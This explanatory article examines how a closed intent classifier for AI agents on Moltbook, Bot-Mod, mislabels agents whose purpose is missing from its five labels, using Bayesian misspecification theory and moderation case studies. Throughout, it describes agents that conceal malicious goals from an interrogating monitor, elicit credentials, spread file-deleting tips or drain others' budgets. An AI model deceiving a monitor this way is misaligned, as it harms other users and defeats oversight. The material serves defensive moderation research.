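# Out-of-taxonomy intent in content moderation: what happens when the true intent has no label

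## Intent labels in content moderation and the case they leave out

Content moderation means reviewing what people and automated accounts post on an online platform and deciding what stays up. Some decisions depend only on a post's wording, but many depend on its purpose. For these, a moderator needs an intent label, a short name for what the poster is trying to do, such as "promotion" or "harassment". Moderators, human or automated, usually pick the label from a taxonomy, a fixed list drawn up in advance. An automated system built on the assumption that one of its labels is always correct is called a closed classifier.

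Sometimes the poster's real purpose is missing from the list of labels. This is called an unlisted intent, or out-of-taxonomy intent. A closed classifier still assigns the post one of the listed labels, often with high confidence. A reviewer may see "spam, 94%" in the moderation log both for ordinary spam and for a post whose purpose the designers never considered.

### Why platforms ask about intent

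Platform rules often depend on what the author meant. *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content* (Wang, Koneru et al., 2025) collects examples from rules in force in May 2024. X's policy on hateful entities covered those that had "systematically and intentionally" supported hateful conduct. Instagram allowed some hate speech when a user shared it to challenge it or raise awareness, and asked such users to make their intent clear. TikTok's definition included content that "intends to or does attack" a protected group, so content could qualify by its effect alone.

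Most detectors rely almost entirely on a post's text. ToxicBERT, a language model that flags toxic comments, labels a vow to kill a housemate over unwashed dishes as a threat. Wang and colleagues reviewed 168 papers on detecting online abuse and looked for features beyond the text that might help to infer intent. The most common was information about the user's account, which 16 papers used. Two papers used the platform's rules. In a review of 42 papers presenting datasets, 20 mentioned intent in the instructions to annotators, and only three of those also supplied context and asked who the target was. Both reviews stop in 2024, so they cover few of the large language models that can now use a policy and a whole conversation when classifying a post.

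Intent is also a contested basis for moderation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some frameworks judge content by observable harm instead, which spares moderators from guessing at a user's state of mind. But a harm-based system still needs a list of harms, and that list can also be incomplete.

One of their proposals is for platforms to ask users to state their purpose when they post, which would provide evidence that the text does not contain. With AI agents, a moderator can go further and question the account at length.

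### Moltbook and the five Bot-Mod labels

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to act on a person's behalf. Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for such agents, launched in January 2026. Meta announced in March that it was buying the site (Associated Press, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook*, 2026), and Moltbook remains active under Meta's ownership. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Many of these agents use OpenClaw, which runs on the owner's device and can access the owner's files, so an agent that talks another into disclosing a password can do real damage.

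*Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) describes a network in which human users configure and steer the agents that post. This gives "intent" a narrower meaning than it has for a human poster. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent's intent as the objective in its system prompt, the standing instructions written by its operator. In an experiment, the researchers write that prompt themselves and so know the agent's intent, but a moderator on the live network cannot see the prompt.

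The Bot-Mod system asks an agent a fixed set of questions and scores how well each of five candidate intents explains the agent's answers. One intent is benign and four are malicious.

| Label | Verdict | What the agent is trying to do |
|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | Benign | Take part in the discussion on its own terms, with no outside objective and nothing to conceal |
| Subtle promotion | Malicious | Steer readers toward a product, service or sales funnel that benefits the poster, while sounding neutral |
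| Narrative pushing | Malicious | Move readers toward an ideological or political position, while sounding even-handed |
| Elicitation | Malicious | Get others to reveal sensitive details such as keys, credentials or configuration, while sounding routine |
| Spam | Malicious | Post the same few, largely irrelevant offers as often as possible, or material outside the community's scope |

The output is a posterior: the probability of each label once the system has counted the evidence. Bot-Mod begins with a prior, its estimate from the post alone. It multiplies each label's prior by the probability of the agent's answer under that label, then divides by the total so that the five results sum to one:

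P(label | answer) = P(label) × P(answer | label) ÷ (sum of the same product over all five labels)

Suppose the prior probability is 0.60 for organic contribution and 0.10 for each of the four malicious labels, and the agent's answer is six times as probable under elicitation as under any other label. The probability of elicitation then rises to 0.40, organic contribution falls to 0.40, and the other three labels share the remaining 0.20. These five labels account for all the probability, so "something else" gets none.

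Al-Lawati and colleagues state that Bot-Mod assumes the true intent is in the taxonomy. If it is not, according to the revised paper of October 2026, the system settles on the closest hypothesis by posterior mass, meaning the listed intent with the highest probability. That intent can rank first even if all five explanations are poor. The revision also lists the closed intent taxonomy as a limitation. An earlier design of Bot-Mod, which took a majority vote over repeated answers from a language model, had the same restriction because the model was instructed to output only the most likely intent from the list.

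### How the list came to have five entries

Al-Lawati and colleagues chose the five labels by starting with intent types from earlier research on social bots and content moderation and keeping those they could observe in Moltbook's communities. A language model, GPT-5-mini, first annotated individual posts and comments. It then reviewed each account's history within a community and grouped posts that seemed to share a purpose, because an account can pursue an agenda even when each of its posts looks harmless. People checked a sample of the results. During this process, the annotators merged overlapping behaviours and dropped types with little support on the platform.

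Rare intents are therefore left out by design, because nobody can fit or test a label without examples. Even some of the labels that were kept have few examples. In an earlier version of the dataset, only 7 of 473 items were spam, and only 4 of those were in the test set, too few for a dependable accuracy figure. But how often an intent appears is a poor guide to how much harm it does, and one agent with an unusual purpose could matter more than a thousand ordinary advertisements.

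The researchers had exported all their Moltbook material by 23 February 2026, less than four weeks after the site opened, so the taxonomy also could not include purposes that operators took up in the spring. The human check was unlikely to make up for this, since its sample was drawn class by class from the existing taxonomy. Reviewers could see that a post had the wrong label, but looking for missing labels was not part of the procedure.

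*When Agents Talk* (2026) identifies 74 classes of malicious activity on Moltbook, while Bot-Mod has four malicious intent labels for the same network. Several activities can serve one purpose, so the difference doesn't mean that 70 intents are missing. A fake giveaway and a planted product review, for example, may both be promotion. Still, the four labels have to cover a wide variety of activities, and any activity whose purpose fits none of them is a case of unlisted intent.

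### Four situations that are easy to confuse

A moderator can mislabel an agent's intent for several reasons that look much the same from outside, and only one of them is that the taxonomy has no label for the true intent.

Some intents fit none of Bot-Mod's five labels. For example, an agent in a coding community might post a setup tip that deletes the files of any agent that follows it. The agent isn't selling anything, arguing for a position, asking for secrets or going off topic, so none of the four malicious labels fits, and "organic contribution" is plainly false. An unlisted intent can also be harmless. A university's agent might post questions to study the replies. That outside objective rules out organic contribution as Bot-Mod defines it, but the other four definitions don't cover what the agent does.

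A listed intent can appear in a new form. For example, an agent might advertise a cryptocurrency wallet through a serialised fable in which the animals who use the wallet prosper. This is still subtle promotion, so the correct label is available, but a classifier whose only examples of promotion were product tips may miss it.

A moderation system may encounter a listed intent in a new community, as when a system fitted on posts about trading and cryptocurrency encounters an agent that promotes a paid meal planner in a cooking community. Al-Lawati and colleagues call this situation "out-of-distribution" and test it using the same five intents in a different set of communities. A reader could easily take the term to mean new intents.

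**An agent may conceal an intent that the taxonomy lists.** For example, an agent asks others which configuration they run, supposedly for a compatibility list, and repeats that story when a moderator questions it. Its real purpose is elicitation. Bot-Mod is designed to address this kind of concealment, and its test agents reproduce it. Each malicious persona has instructions to sound neutral, even-handed, helpful or routine while it pursues its goal.

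These situations can occur together. The agent with the destructive setup tip would presumably hide its purpose too, and good questioning might reveal it. The classifier would then have excellent evidence of sabotage but still have to choose among five labels, none of which means sabotage. More training examples help with fables, and wider sampling helps with cooking communities, but neither adds the missing label.

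Whether an intent falls outside the taxonomy also depends on how broadly the designers define the labels. If "elicitation" covered any attempt to make other agents act against their owners' interests, the setup tip would count as a new form of a listed intent. Broader definitions leave fewer gaps, but they make the labels less useful to a moderator deciding what to do next.

### Counting the errors

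Evaluations of moderation systems rely on a few standard rates, all calculated from a table like the one below. The invented counts describe a system that has judged 1,000 agents, 100 of them malicious.

| | System flags the agent | System passes the agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious agents | 67 | 33 | 100 |
| Benign agents | 81 | 819 | 900 |

Recall is the share of malicious agents that the system catches, here 67 of 100, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign agents that it wrongly flags, here 81 of 900, or 9%. Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 67 of 148, or about 45%. F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 0.54. It is high only when precision and recall are both reasonably high.

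The recall and false-positive rate in the table are close to those that Al-Lawati and colleagues report for Bot-Mod in the communities it was tuned for. Their precision is much higher, at 85%, because malicious items make up a larger share of their test set. Their reported rates imply a share of more than two fifths, compared with a tenth in the table. Applying a test-set F1 score to a live network therefore requires knowing how common malicious agents are there, because a much larger share of the same system's flags will be false alarms where such agents are scarce.

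Bot-Mod's headline score combines two F1 scores, one for the verdict (benign or malicious) and one for the exact intent. In an earlier version of the paper, the verdict had a weight of 0.7. Confusing promotion with narrative pushing therefore lowers the score less than labeling either one organic.

Neither figure reflects unlisted intents unless the test includes them. Al-Lawati and colleagues generated their test agents from the five labels, so their recall covers only those intents. Suppose the network in the table also held 25 malicious agents with intents outside the taxonomy, and the system flagged five of them. It would have caught 72 of 125 malicious agents, a recall of 58%, but the recall measured by a test built from the taxonomy would still be 67%.

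## What a closed classifier does with an intent it has no label for

Bot-Mod's arithmetic determines how it handles an unlisted intent, so we can work out its behaviour without observing an agent with such an intent.

### The starting estimate

Bot-Mod first gives the post and its community's name to a moderator model, the small language model Qwen3-8B, and asks for the most likely of five labels, which the prompt names but does not define. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. Al-Lawati and colleagues read these probabilities when the model begins to write a label. For each label, they add up the probabilities of the tokens that could begin its name, leaving out any token that could begin more than one label's name.

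Bot-Mod then flattens the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T, with T = 7.86, and rescaling the five values so that they sum to one. The researchers chose T to make the true intents of their training agents as probable as possible. A value so far above one implies that the raw probabilities were much too extreme. Finally, Bot-Mod reduces each value by a tenth and adds 2 percentage points. If the raw probability of organic contribution is 99% and the other four labels split the remaining 1% equally, flattening reduces the 99% to 35%, and the final step reduces it to 33%.

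The equal shares prevent any label from starting at zero. Every later step multiplies, so a label that started at zero would stay there whatever the agent answered. With a floor of 2%, any listed intent can recover from a misleading post. Bot-Mod divides the whole tenth among the five labels, so an unlisted intent gets no share.

### Three questions and five personas

Bot-Mod then asks up to three questions, using techniques from research on investigative interviewing. It first asks something the agent is unlikely to have prepared for, such as how it chose where to post. Next it asks for details a moderator could check, such as which links the agent has shared and in which threads. Finally, it uses the Scharff technique, in which it confidently claims that the agent is serving some goal outside the discussion and invites the agent to correct the claim. Bot-Mod has four wordings for each technique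 and picks one at random, so an agent cannot rehearse a reply to an exact question.

Bot-Mod measures how predictable each answer would be from an agent with each of the five intents, rather than having a language model read the answers and judge the agent's intent. For each intent, it opens a fresh session of the moderator model and instructs it to act as a community member with that goal, such as steering people toward a product. It supplies the post, the question and the agent's real answer, then reads the probability that the model assigns to each token of that answer. The model generates no text during scoring, and its prompt doesn't include the agent's earlier answers.

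Bot-Mod takes the logarithm of each token's probability and averages over the answer. Some personas give higher probabilities than others to almost any answer, so these averages are not directly comparable. To correct for this, Bot-Mod subtracts a base rate, the persona's usual average for answers to the same type of question. The difference is the fit score:

fit score = average log-probability per token under the intent − usual average under that intent

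A fit score of zero means the intent explains the answer about as well as usual. A score of −0.20 means the answer's tokens were typically about 18% less probable than usual, and −0.50 means about 39% less.

Al-Lawati and colleagues estimated the base rates by pairing each training answer with a post from a different training item. These rates should be easy to beat, because an answer should normally be easier to predict with its own post than with an unrelated one. Most answers should therefore score above zero under at least one persona. If all five scores are negative, no persona on the list explains the answer well.

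This way of scoring works fairly well for listed intents. In the communities Bot-Mod was tuned for, interrogation raised its combined score from 0.610 to 0.736. Even when the researchers told malicious agents to behave benignly if a moderator questioned them, Bot-Mod's recall rose slightly, from 67.2% to 70.6%, while the recall of a language model judging answers to the same questions fell from 63.9% to 52.6%. An agent that suddenly protests its innocence answers less like a genuine participant, which lowers the probability of its answer under the organic persona.

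### Updating, stopping and flagging

After each answer, Bot-Mod updates the probability of every intent t:

P_k(t) ∝ P_{k−1}(t) × exp(β × fit score of answer k under t)

Here P_k(t) is the probability after k answers, and ∝ means the five results still need rescaling to sum to one. The constant β, which the researchers also fitted to the training agents, is 15.4. Bot-Mod averages over an answer's tokens before multiplying by β, so every answer has the weight of about 15 tokens, whatever its length. Under the ordinary form of Bayes' rule, every token would count in full, and a 150-token answer could carry ten times as much evidence as a 15-token one.

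Bot-Mod then adds up the probabilities of the four malicious intents. It stops questioning the agent once this total or the probability of organic contribution reaches 98%, or once the agent has answered three questions. If the malicious total is at least 50%, Bot-Mod flags the agent and reports the most probable malicious intent as the type. It can therefore flag an agent even when each malicious intent is improbable on its own. For example, it would flag an agent with 45% on organic contribution, 20% on elicitation and 35% spread over the other three intents, and log it as a case of elicitation.

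Only about a fifth of the test items reached the 98% level. Bot-Mod's verdict was right for 93% of them, compared with 77% of the remaining items in familiar communities and 73% in new ones. High confidence is informative when the true intent is on the list. But the agents used for fitting and testing all had listed intents, so the 93% figure can't be used to judge verdicts on an agent whose intent has no label.

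### An invented example: wasted tool calls

Al-Lawati and colleagues mention in their introduction that a malicious agent could get others to make unnecessary tool calls, which are requests to outside software, often for a fee. For example, an agent in a coding community might recommend checking every search result with five more calls to a paid service. The agent has no stake in the service, and its operator only wants other agents to run up large bills.

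The written definition of elicitation includes prompting others to "perform actions", so a human annotator might use that label here. Bot-Mod doesn't use the written definition. Its prior uses the label's name, and its scoring uses a persona whose only goal is to obtain secrets. That goal doesn't cover wasting money, so this agent's intent is unlisted for the scoring step.

The numbers in the table below are invented. No persona explains the agent's answers well, but the organic persona explains them best because the agent discusses code fluently. Every answer gets the same five fit scores to keep the arithmetic simple.

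| Intent | Prior | Fit score for each answer | After one answer | After two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic contribution | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.949 | 0.992 |
| Elicitation | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| Subtle promotion | 0.12 | −0.40 | 0.009 | under 0.001 |
| Narrative pushing | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.007 | under 0.001 |
| Spam | 0.08 | −0.50 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |

For organic contribution, the first update multiplies 0.60 by exp(15.4 × −0.20), or 0.0460, which gives 0.02758. For elicitation, it multiplies 0.10 by exp(15.4 × −0.30), which gives 0.00099. The other three products are smaller still, and all five sum to 0.02906. Dividing 0.02758 by that sum gives organic contribution a probability of 0.949. The second answer raises it to 0.992, which is above the stopping level. Bot-Mod therefore ends the interrogation and passes the agent, even though every listed intent, including organic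 contribution, fit both answers worse than usual.

Bot-Mod stops questioning after two answers, so it never puts its claim about a hidden goal to the agent. In the researchers' tests, leaving out that question lowered the combined score more than leaving out either of the others. Early stops like this occur on only about a tenth of test items. Here, the questioning stops early because the prior already favours organic contribution and both answers support it.

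A small change in the scores reverses the verdict. If the elicitation persona scores −0.20 and the organic persona −0.30, with everything else as before, the malicious total starts at 0.40 and rises to 0.46, 0.78 and 0.94 after the three answers. Bot-Mod runs out of questions without reaching 98% and flags the agent for elicitation, although the agent's true intent was never to obtain secrets.

Even that swap is larger than necessary. Organic contribution starts out six times as probable as elicitation, but elicitation can cancel this advantage over three answers by scoring about 0.04 higher per token on each. The fit scores in the example are 0.20 to 0.50 below normal, so a difference much smaller than any explanation's shortfall can decide the verdict.

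### How rescaling hides a poor fit

Adding 0.50 to every fit score in the table leaves the posterior at 0.949 after one answer and 0.992 after two. Organic contribution now has a score of +0.30 and spam has zero, and every intent explains the answers at least as well as usual. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies each of the five products by exp(βc). Bot-Mod divides each product by their sum, which is multiplied by the same factor, so the factor cancels.

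The sum itself contains the information about overall fit. The denominator in Bayes' rule is the probability of the data averaged over all the hypotheses, weighted by their priors. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) calls this the prior predictive distribution. Bot-Mod's sum is a rough counterpart, and it equals 1 if all five fit scores are zero. For the first answer in the table, the sum is about 0.03, and after the addition of 0.50 it is about 64. The second sum is more than 2,000 times the first, but the posterior is the same.

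Bot-Mod outputs a verdict and an intent type, and neither depends on the size of this sum. A moderator who sees 0.992 cannot tell whether organic contribution explained the answers well or was the least bad of five poor explanations. Adding a hypothesis for "none of the listed intents" would let poor overall fit affect the posterior, because the probability would then be divided between the listed intents and something outside the list.

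### The posterior settles on the closest wrong hypothesis

Any system that applies Bayes' rule to a fixed list of hypotheses behaves similarly. Statisticians call a model misspecified when none of its hypotheses matches the process that generates the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior still narrows to a subset of the hypotheses as data accumulate. Berk called this subset the asymptotic carrier. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) gives the modern form of the theorem, in which the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth.

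For observations y with true distribution P, the divergence of a hypothesis Q is:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) × log(P(y) ÷ Q(y))

The sum runs over all possible observations. The divergence is the average amount by which an observation's log-probability under the truth exceeds its log-probability under the hypothesis. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so the divergence isn't a distance in the everyday sense.

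*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates misspecification with a coin and only two hypotheses, one giving heads a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.8. If the true probability is 0.6, both hypotheses are wrong, but 0.8 is closer, with a divergence of 0.105 compared with 0.382 for 0.2.

For a finite list, the proof needs little more than the law of large numbers. Take two hypotheses, Q₁ and Q₂. After n independent observations, Bayes' rule gives:

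log(posterior odds of Q₁ over Q₂) = log(prior odds) + Σ log(Q₁(y) ÷ Q₂(y))

Divided by n, this sum over the observed data approaches the average of its terms under the true distribution P. That average equals D(P‖Q₂) − D(P‖Q₁), because the terms that involve only P cancel. If Q₁ is closer to P, the difference is a positive number c, and the odds in favour of Q₁ grow roughly like exp(cn). The prior odds stay fixed, so they eventually stop mattering. The same argument applies to every rival on a finite list, so their combined probability shrinks to zero.

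For the coin, c is 0.277 per toss. Suppose 50 tosses produce 30 heads, the proportion expected from the true coin. With even prior odds, the posterior odds for 0.8 over 0.2 are 4 to the power 10, or about a million to one, so the posterior puts almost all its probability on 0.8. Yet the data contradict that hypothesis, because a coin with a 0.8 chance of heads should produce about 40 heads in 50 tosses, and 30 is three and a half standard deviations below that.

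### Conditions on the result

With a finite list of fixed hypotheses, the conditions are mild. The observations must be independent draws from one distribution. The closest hypothesis must start with a probability above zero, which Bot-Mod ensures by giving every listed intent the same starting probability. Its divergence must also be finite, so it cannot assign zero probability to anything that actually occurs. For the posterior to settle on one hypothesis, there must be a single closest one.

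Infinite sets of hypotheses need further conditions. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, require the prior to place enough probability near the closest hypothesis, and they limit the complexity of the set with an entropy condition. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give a simpler proof and use examples to show that prior probability near the closest hypothesis is not enough alone. They also offer a preliminary extension to observations that are independent but come from different distributions.

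Bot-Mod doesn't meet these assumptions. It collects at most three answers, whereas the theorem describes what happens as the number of observations grows without limit. The three questions differ in kind, so their answers have different distributions. The agent can also see its earlier answers while writing the next one, so the answers aren't independent, although the update treats them as if they were.

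Subtracting the base rates also changes what "closest" means. If the questioning continued indefinitely, the classifier would choose the intent with the highest average fit score, which may not be the one with the smallest divergence. Suppose an agent's answers average −2.0 per token under the promotion persona, which usually gives −1.7, and −2.1 under the narrative persona, which usually gives −2.0. The promotion persona predicts the answers better, but the narrative persona has the higher fit score (−0.1 against −0.3) because its average is closer to its usual level.

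Which wrong label Bot-Mod gives an agent could also depend on the questions it asks. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) analyses learners whose actions affect what they observe, and finds that the closest hypotheses depend on the mix of actions. An interrogator's questions are actions in this sense.

### Why more evidence can raise confidence in a wrong label

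The odds between two hypotheses grow at a rate that depends only on the difference between their divergences. The odds of a bad explanation over a slightly worse one can therefore grow as fast as the odds of a good explanation over a fair one. In the tool-call example, each answer multiplies the odds of organic contribution over elicitation by exp(15.4 × 0.10), or about 4.7, and would do so even if both scores were ten points lower.

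Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that further questions could improve decisions in their hardest cases, which is plausible when the right label is available. But in the swapped version of the example, a fourth answer with the same scores would push the malicious total from 0.94 to 0.99, and Bot-Mod would stop with high confidence that the intent is elicitation. Each extra answer would also add evidence that none of the five intents fits, but the rescaling removes that evidence.

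*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes an extreme version. An observer knows that the world is in one of two states. In state A, each signal reads "a" with a fixed probability above one half and "b" otherwise, and in state B the probabilities are reversed. Every signal the observer receives reads "a". If the fixed probability is 70%, an observer who began with even odds favors state A by about 23 million to one after 20 signals. But in state A, only about 14 of those 20 signals would be expected to read "a", and the chance of all 20 doing so is less than one in a thousand. The observer also becomes more confident that 70% of future signals will read "a", even though every signal so far has. This happens because the observer's assumption about how each state produces signals is fixed, so no amount of data can change it.

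Biologists have met this problem in real data. *Introduction. Statistical and computational challenges in molecular phylogenetics and evolution* reports that Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees can become increasingly certain of an incorrect result with very large datasets. This happens when the candidate trees are nearly equally correct or nearly equally wrong. New prior distributions for branch lengths improved the results. A missing intent label is harder to repair this way, because no prior over the five listed intents can give probability to a sixth.

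### When two labels are equally close

If several hypotheses are tied for closest, the posterior concentrates on the tied group but may never converge to a fixed division among them, as an example in Berk's 1966 paper shows. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which the posterior does converge to a single point, again without assuming that the model is correct.

A system can be nearly certain of one of two equally wrong answers, giving a moderator no warning that the two are tied. Suppose Grünwald and van Ommen's coin is fair, so that 0.2 and 0.8 are equally wrong. If 100 tosses happen to give 52 heads and 48 tails, the surplus of four heads puts the odds in favour of 0.8 at 4 to the power 4, or 256 to one, which is a posterior of 99.6%. With 48 heads and 52 tails, 0.2 would get the same posterior. As the tosses continue, the favoured value switches repeatedly,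 with long stretches of near certainty in between.

Near-ties also slow learning. Grünwald and van Ommen calculate that when the true probability of heads is 0.6, the posterior still favours the worse hypothesis about 10% of the time after 50 tosses. If the true probability were 0.8, it would do so about 2 times in 100,000.

When an agent's intent is unlisted, two listed intents could explain its behavior almost equally badly. The classifier's choice between them could then depend on the prior, the random choice of question wording and chance phrasing in the agent's replies. Two agents with identical instructions might receive different labels, both with high confidence.

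### What tempering does and does not repair

A common remedy for overconfidence is to temper the likelihood, which means giving the data less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes. Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

tempered posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and with η = 0 the posterior stays equal to the prior. Bot-Mod already tempers heavily, since its β of 15.4 gives a 150-token answer the same weight as η = 0.1 would.

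Grünwald and van Ommen tested tempering on a problem where ordinary Bayesian updating failed badly. They fitted curves to data in which about half the points lay exactly at the origin and the rest were noisy, while every candidate model assumed the same amount of noise everywhere. The candidates included a simple curve that matched the true relationship, but as the data grew, the posterior moved to increasingly complicated curves. In one experiment, its squared prediction error was about three times the best achievable until the sample reached about 100 points. This happened even though the prior gave substantial weight to the simple models, so theorems about concentration on the closest hypothesis do not automatically apply to large sets of models.

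Their method, SafeBayes, chooses η from the data. For each candidate value of η, it goes through the observations in order and adds up the expected error of predicting the next observation with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior. It then picks the value with the lowest total. In one illustration it chose an η of about 0.4, and the predictions were good again. Choosing η by standard Bayesian methods failed in the same experiments.

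Tempering worked there because the set contained a good hypothesis and the posterior was not settling on it. When the true intent is unlisted, the set contains no good hypothesis. A lower η shrinks the differences between the listed intents but does not change their order under the likelihood, so the posterior still settles on the same wrong label, only more slowly. If β in the tool-call example were half as large, organic contribution would reach 0.949 after two answers instead of one, and 0.980 after three, so Bot-Mod would still pass the agent after one extra question.

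The extra question may be worth asking, and with lower confidence, fewer agents would pass the 98% level on thin evidence. But tempering weakens the evidence about every agent, including those whose intent is on the list, so it cannot distinguish a well-explained answer from a badly explained one.

Grünwald and van Ommen also treat a posterior that repeatedly fails to concentrate as a sign of misspecification. This sign could reveal the problem in the fair coin example over a long run of tosses, because the leading hypothesis keeps changing. It would be of little use for the tool-call agent, whose posterior settles on organic contribution within two answers. Reducing β to zero wouldn't help either, since Bot-Mod would then return its prior, which divides all the probability among the same five labels.

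## Which wrong label a new intent receives, and what follows

A system that has no label for a post's true intent may either pass or flag the post, whether that intent is harmful or harmless.

| Unlisted intent | Verdict | What follows | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Pass | The activity continues | Other users, or the owners of other agents |
| Harmful | Flag, under a listed type | Moderators respond to a different problem | Victims, and moderators working from a wrong description |
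| Harmless | Flag | The poster may lose a post or an account | The poster, and readers who wanted the post |
| Harmless | Pass | The decision is right but the log entry is wrong | Whoever relies on the log later |

### Who pays for each mistake

When Bot-Mod passes the agent that talks others into needless tool calls, the owners of those other agents pay the bills. The platform may not find out for some time, because nobody has a reason to recheck an agent that has passed. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how Sangfor supplies businesses with a guard model, a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of an AI system. They report that harms missing from its training are discovered mainly through customers, such as a bank that noticed gambling requests the model had let through.

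Flagging content under the wrong type can lead to the wrong response. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Beyond Extremism* (2026) describes online networks that have no political or religious goal but coerce children into self-harm or celebrate mass killers. Platforms have spent two decades developing measures against terrorism, such as lists of banned organisations and messages that counter an ideology. These measures are poorly suited to loose networks without an ideology. The Institute wants platforms to put more weight on child protection, because many participants are both victims and perpetrators.

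The type can also determine whether anyone responds. Hadley's *Violently Fixated Individuals* discusses the attacker who killed three children in Southport, England, in July 2024. Prevent, the UK's counter-radicalisation programme, had received three referrals about him between 2019 and 2021. It did not accept him because nobody had identified a terrorist ideology, and a violent person who fitted no ideology fell outside its criteria. People made that decision, not a classifier, and nobody can say whether accepting him would have prevented the attack.

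When a harmless poster with an unlisted intent is flagged, the poster suffers the consequences. Bot-Mod might flag the university agent that posts questions to study the replies, since an agent that keeps asking questions may look like one that wants secrets. Al-Lawati and colleagues consider flagging a benign agent worse than missing a malicious one. That ranking is reasonable if a flag means suspension and the typical malicious agent is an advertiser. It is harder to defend if the malicious agent steals credentials, and when an intent is unlisted, the designers have no estimate of its harm to weigh.

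### What a wrong type does to the records

Giving correctly flagged content the wrong type distorts any statistics compiled from the flags. A reporting form in the United States caused a large error of this kind. Technology companies use it to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), and it has a single checkbox for "Generative AI". In the first half of 2025, NCMEC received about 485,000 reports with that box ticked, and the *New York Times* wrote of a flood of AI-generated images.

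Amazon had filed 380,000 of those reports, and none of them concerned AI-generated material. The company had scanned data intended for training its AI models and found apparent matches with known images. *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) points out that at least 78% of the ticked reports therefore involved no AI-generated material. The misunderstanding lasted about six months and appeared in a press release for a Senate bill.

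The form had no separate option for known material in training data, so these reports looked the same as reports of newly generated images. More options would not have fixed the lack of detail in the reports. NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that a report's usefulness depends on the details the company supplies, and Amazon's reports did not include the files. In 2025, NCMEC counted 1.5 million AI-related reports, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon and contained nothing investigators could act on. NCMEC now sorts the rest into five categories, including one for material companies found in training data.

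A moderation log can mislead in the same way. If Bot-Mod labels sabotage as elicitation, the elicitation count rises and the platform may spend money on protecting passwords. Sabotage won't appear in the log however common it becomes, because the log has no row for it.

A wrong label also makes appeals harder to decide fairly. Suppose the platform suspends an agent for elicitation when it was committing sabotage, and the owner shows that it never asked anyone for a secret. A reviewer who considers only the stated charge has to restore a harmful agent, while one who upholds the suspension enforces a rule the agent didn't break and gives the owner no chance to answer the real charge.

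The mistake can spread through training data. If a saboteur's posts about configuration were labeled elicitation and developers retrain a classifier on past decisions, the classifier becomes more likely to treat honest posts on the subject as suspicious. If the original system passed the saboteur, its posts become examples of organic contribution, and the classifier becomes more likely to pass the next saboteur too. A test set drawn from the same log would hide the problem because it would treat the wrong label as correct.

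### How the form of the output changes the result

Suppose three systems judge the agent whose setup tip deletes files. The scores here are invented.

- A system that must choose among Bot-Mod's five labels gives elicitation 0.36, organic contribution 0.34 and the other three labels 0.30 between them. It reports elicitation, the nearest match.
- A system with four separate yes-or-no detectors gives elicitation 0.30, spam 0.15, promotion 0.10 and narrative pushing 0.05. None reaches the threshold of 0.50, so it passes the agent.
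- A system that asks only whether the post is harmful gives 0.70. It flags the agent but offers no type.

With competing labels, the set of available labels affects who gets accused. If every label is a violation, every poster with an unlisted intent is accused of one. If one label is benign and broadly defined, it may be the closest match for an unlisted intent, as it was for the tool-call agent.

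Separate detectors' scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so all of them can be low. Such a system labels a post "safe" when no detector fires, without testing for safety itself. The more precisely each detector responds to its own harm, the more reliably a new harm gets through. This design is also less likely to flag harmless posters with unusual purposes, because their posts don't trigger any detector either.

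Written rules can leave the same kind of gap. In 2023, Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only videos created or altered with AI that showed people saying words they had not said. A Facebook user posted footage of President Biden that used no AI and no false words, but was looped by ordinary editing so that he seemed to touch his adult granddaughter inappropriately. Another user reported the post as hate speech, and Meta automatically closed the report without review. On appeal, a human reviewer found no violation.

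The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed in February 2024 that the video broke no rule and left it up. The Board called the rule incoherent because it depended on how a video was made rather than on the harm the rule was meant to prevent. It also thought the edit too obvious to mislead most viewers, so the case is better evidence of a gap in the rules than of serious harm.

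Guard models with fixed category lists can also have such gaps. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares models on nine kinds of harmful image. Llama Guard, which has 14 fixed categories, had an F1 of 44.6 out of 100 for sexual images but zero for spam. ShieldGemma 2 reached 48.4 for spam, so a fixed list does not always lead to a miss.

A general verdict can catch a harm that nobody has named, because it can rely on features that many harms share, such as deception or danger. Bot-Mod gets part of this benefit by adding up its four malicious probabilities before it picks a type. Al-Lawati and colleagues tested it, without refitting, on simulated LinkedIn conversations in which an attacker posed as a recruiter, journalist or funding officer to extract information. Its verdict had an F1 of 0.867, compared with 0.795 for the best alternative. But extracting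 information is close to elicitation, so this is better evidence that Bot-Mod can handle a new setting than that it can handle a new intent.

### Where Bot-Mod's mistakes fall

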